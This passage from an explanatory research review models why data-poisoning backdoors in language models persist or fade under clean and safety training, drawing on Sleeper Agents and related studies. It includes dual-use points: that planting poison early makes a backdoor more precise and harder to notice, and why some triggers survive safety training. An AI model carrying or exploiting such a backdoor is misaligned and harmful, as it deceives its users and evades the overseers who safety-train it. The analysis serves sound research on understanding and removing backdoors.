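The *Sleeper Agents* experiments used larger models than Souly and colleagues did, planted the backdoor later in training, and included reinforcement learning in the safety training. Any of these differences could explain why the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors lasted longer.

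### Why a backdoor should last, and why it fades

The simplest theory, a linear model, predicts that clean training without weight decay will never remove a backdoor. Clean examples lack the trigger, so they do not change the trigger weight $b$, which stays at the value it had after poisoning. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning result is close to this prediction. The theory also explains why the triggered images are useful for unlearning, since they are the only examples that change $b$.

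The ASR can fall even while $b$ stays constant, because it depends on how $\alpha b$ compares with the original class signal $a$. With logistic loss and clean data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, $a$ grows for as long as training continues, but each further unit of growth takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

Weight decay shrinks $b$ directly, but it is also too slow to explain the Pythia results. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, which are ordinary values for language models, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000, which adds up to 1.7% over 1,700 steps.

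That leaves the features that the trigger shares with clean text, and the drift of the network's internal features as clean training continues. A neural network has no single trigger weight. It represents the trigger through many features, some of which ordinary text also uses, and clean examples correct the backdoor's effect on those. To illustrate, suppose the backdoor's effect on the output is a sum of contributions $c_i$ from different directions in weight space, and clean training corrects direction $i$ at a rate $\kappa_i$ per step. After $t$ steps, the remaining effect is

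$$\sum_i c_i\, e^{-\kappa_i t}.$$

A direction that clean text never uses has $\kappa_i = 0$ and keeps its contribution forever. If four equal contributions decay at rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, 82% of the effect remains after 10 steps, 57% after 100, 32% after 1,000 and 9% after 10,000. The effect falls by about 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training, which is the logarithmic pattern that Souly and colleagues saw. Curves for different backdoors can also cross, as theirs did, if one backdoor has more of its effect in both the fastest and the slowest directions. They could not cross if both backdoors started at the same level and each faded at a single constant rate.

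This calculation is not a published result. It describes the model's output, and the ASR can stay near 100% until that output has weakened considerably. It does fit the quick recovery of accuracy on inputs with phrases that resemble the trigger. These phrases probably share more features with ordinary text than the trigger does, so clean training corrects the model's response to them first. An attacker therefore benefits from planting the poison early, because later clean training makes the backdoor more precise and harder to notice.

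The same reasoning may explain why Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor outlasted the one for harmful requests. Safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly counteract a backdoor that makes the model comply. It contains few examples that resemble a meaningless keyword followed by random tokens.

The theories of Flynn and colleagues, Seddik and Seddik, and Li and Liu describe training on poisoned data but don't give the rate at which a backdoor is forgotten afterwards. Halder and colleagues come closer, because they model how quickly training corrects errors in steep and flat directions of the loss, but they apply this model to damage on clean text. Predicting how fast a backdoor fades would also require knowing how much of its effect lies in each direction, which Souly and colleagues did not measure.
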